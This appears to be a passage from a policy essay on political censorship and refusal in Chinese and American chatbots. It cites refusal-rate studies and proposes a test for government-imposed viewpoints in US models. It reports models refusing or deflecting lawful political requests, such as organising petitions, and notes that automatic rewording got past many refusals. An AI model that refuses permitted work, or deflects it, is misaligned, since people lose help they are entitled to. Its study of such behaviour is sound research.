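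A national standard that took effect that month, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, but "all other questions shall be answered". The standard therefore covers both excessive and insufficient refusal, which a refusal gap cannot do. It is also openly partisan, which shows that a precise rule need not be neutral. The standard's American translators doubt that China can enforce its stricter parts.

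In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked Chinese and other models 145 political questions. CEIAS reports that the Chinese models refused 30–60% of the time, compared with 0–3% for Western ones. The difference shrank on less sensitive questions, so general caution or weaker technology can't fully explain it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, came closer to isolating the effect of politics. They wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity on 18 topics, such as pension reform and election procedures. Each request had a version set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in invented towns, and the versions differed only in the setting and the name of the government. The table shows how often the models explicitly refused in English.

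| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in invented towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

When the researchers asked Kimi, a Chinese model, to help organise a petition in a Canadian city, it gave a detailed plan. When they changed the city to a Chinese one, it refused and referred them to official channels.

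The Chinese models also often refused requests to organise people, even in support of the government. They refused 53.7% of these pro-government requests, compared with 41.7% of requests to express opposition without organising anyone. A test that compared only praise and criticism of the government would have missed this pattern, which matches earlier research on censorship of Chinese social media.

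The models refused more ordinary criticism than that research would predict. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests, the three models that never refused to classify them correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time, so the models were not simply confusing criticism with organising. One possible reason for the extra refusals is that a developer risks punishment for allowing too much but not for refusing too much. American penalties are much weaker, but a vendor unsure what counts as a "dogma" could also limit its risk by having its chatbot give vague answers about race or sex.

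None of this proves that Chinese regulation caused the refusals. Liu and colleagues stress that the models also differ in training data, design and developers' choices. The American models also refused far more often when a request was set in China, perhaps because they treated political organising there as dangerous for the user, or because they had absorbed attitudes from Chinese text. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, were friendlier to Beijing when they answered in Chinese, which fits the second explanation.

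The gap between China and foreign democracies was 62 percentage points for the Chinese models and 23 for the American models. The 39-point difference is better evidence of something specific to how Chinese models are developed than the full 62 points.

### A test for American models

A tester could adapt Liu and colleagues' method to look for a viewpoint imposed by Washington. The tester would write requests to criticise, defend or organise around a policy, changing only whether the policy was attributed to Trump, a Democratic president, a foreign leader or an invented leader. A second set would contain requests for help explaining or defending ideas that the order names, such as systemic racism, and contested ideas from the right. The tester would then run both sets on models released before 2025 and models released after the order.

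Older and newer models differ in many ways, so the test needs a comparison group, such as developers with no prospect of selling to the American government. For each model, the tester would take the percentage of answers about Trump that were unhelpful and subtract the equivalent percentage for an invented leader. Suppose this difference rose from 1 to 9 percentage points among federal vendors and from 2 to 4 among the others. The vendors' extra rise would be (9 − 1) − (4 − 2) = 6 percentage points.

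Even that result could have an innocent explanation, because chatbots may be more careful about any sitting president. The tester would have to check whether earlier models protected Biden in the same way. The clearest sign of an imposed viewpoint would be that chatbots became less helpful with criticising Trump, or with defending the ideas the order names, without a similar change for the other side. More equal help for both sides would suggest better practice if criticism of Trump stayed as easy to get as before.

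Counting refusals would not be enough to test neutrality. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models' refusal gap between China and foreign democracies shrank by about 42 points, but the share of answers that deflected the request without refusing it rose from 2% to 23%. Wording also matters. In a separate, preliminary test, Chinese models answered 74.5% of the English requests they had first refused once those requests were automatically reworded. An American test would need to score deflection and slant, and to try several versions of each request. It should also include the versions of chatbots that agencies use, which may differ from the public ones.

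Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest attempt to track changes is *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, which tested OpenAI's models and DeepSeek every two weeks in the summer of 2025. GPT-4.1 began refusing more material about Israel in August. GPT-5 began refusing material about abortion medication in early September, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who send such drugs by mail. The study treated such coincidences as leads to investigate, and it had no baseline from before 2025.

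Timoneda's comparison of two Grok releases is no substitute, because it covered only one company, whose owner had his own reasons to change the chatbot, and none of the topics concerned the American government.

Liu and colleagues' results cover a small part of the test. Their foreign settings included American cities for at least three of the 18 topics, including union rules, election procedures and campus speech. The four American models did not explicitly refuse any of these requests, even when the user wanted to organise opposition. This is evidence against crude protection of the American government, but it does not rule out subtler favouritism, because the requests named no politician and the researchers counted only explicit refusals.
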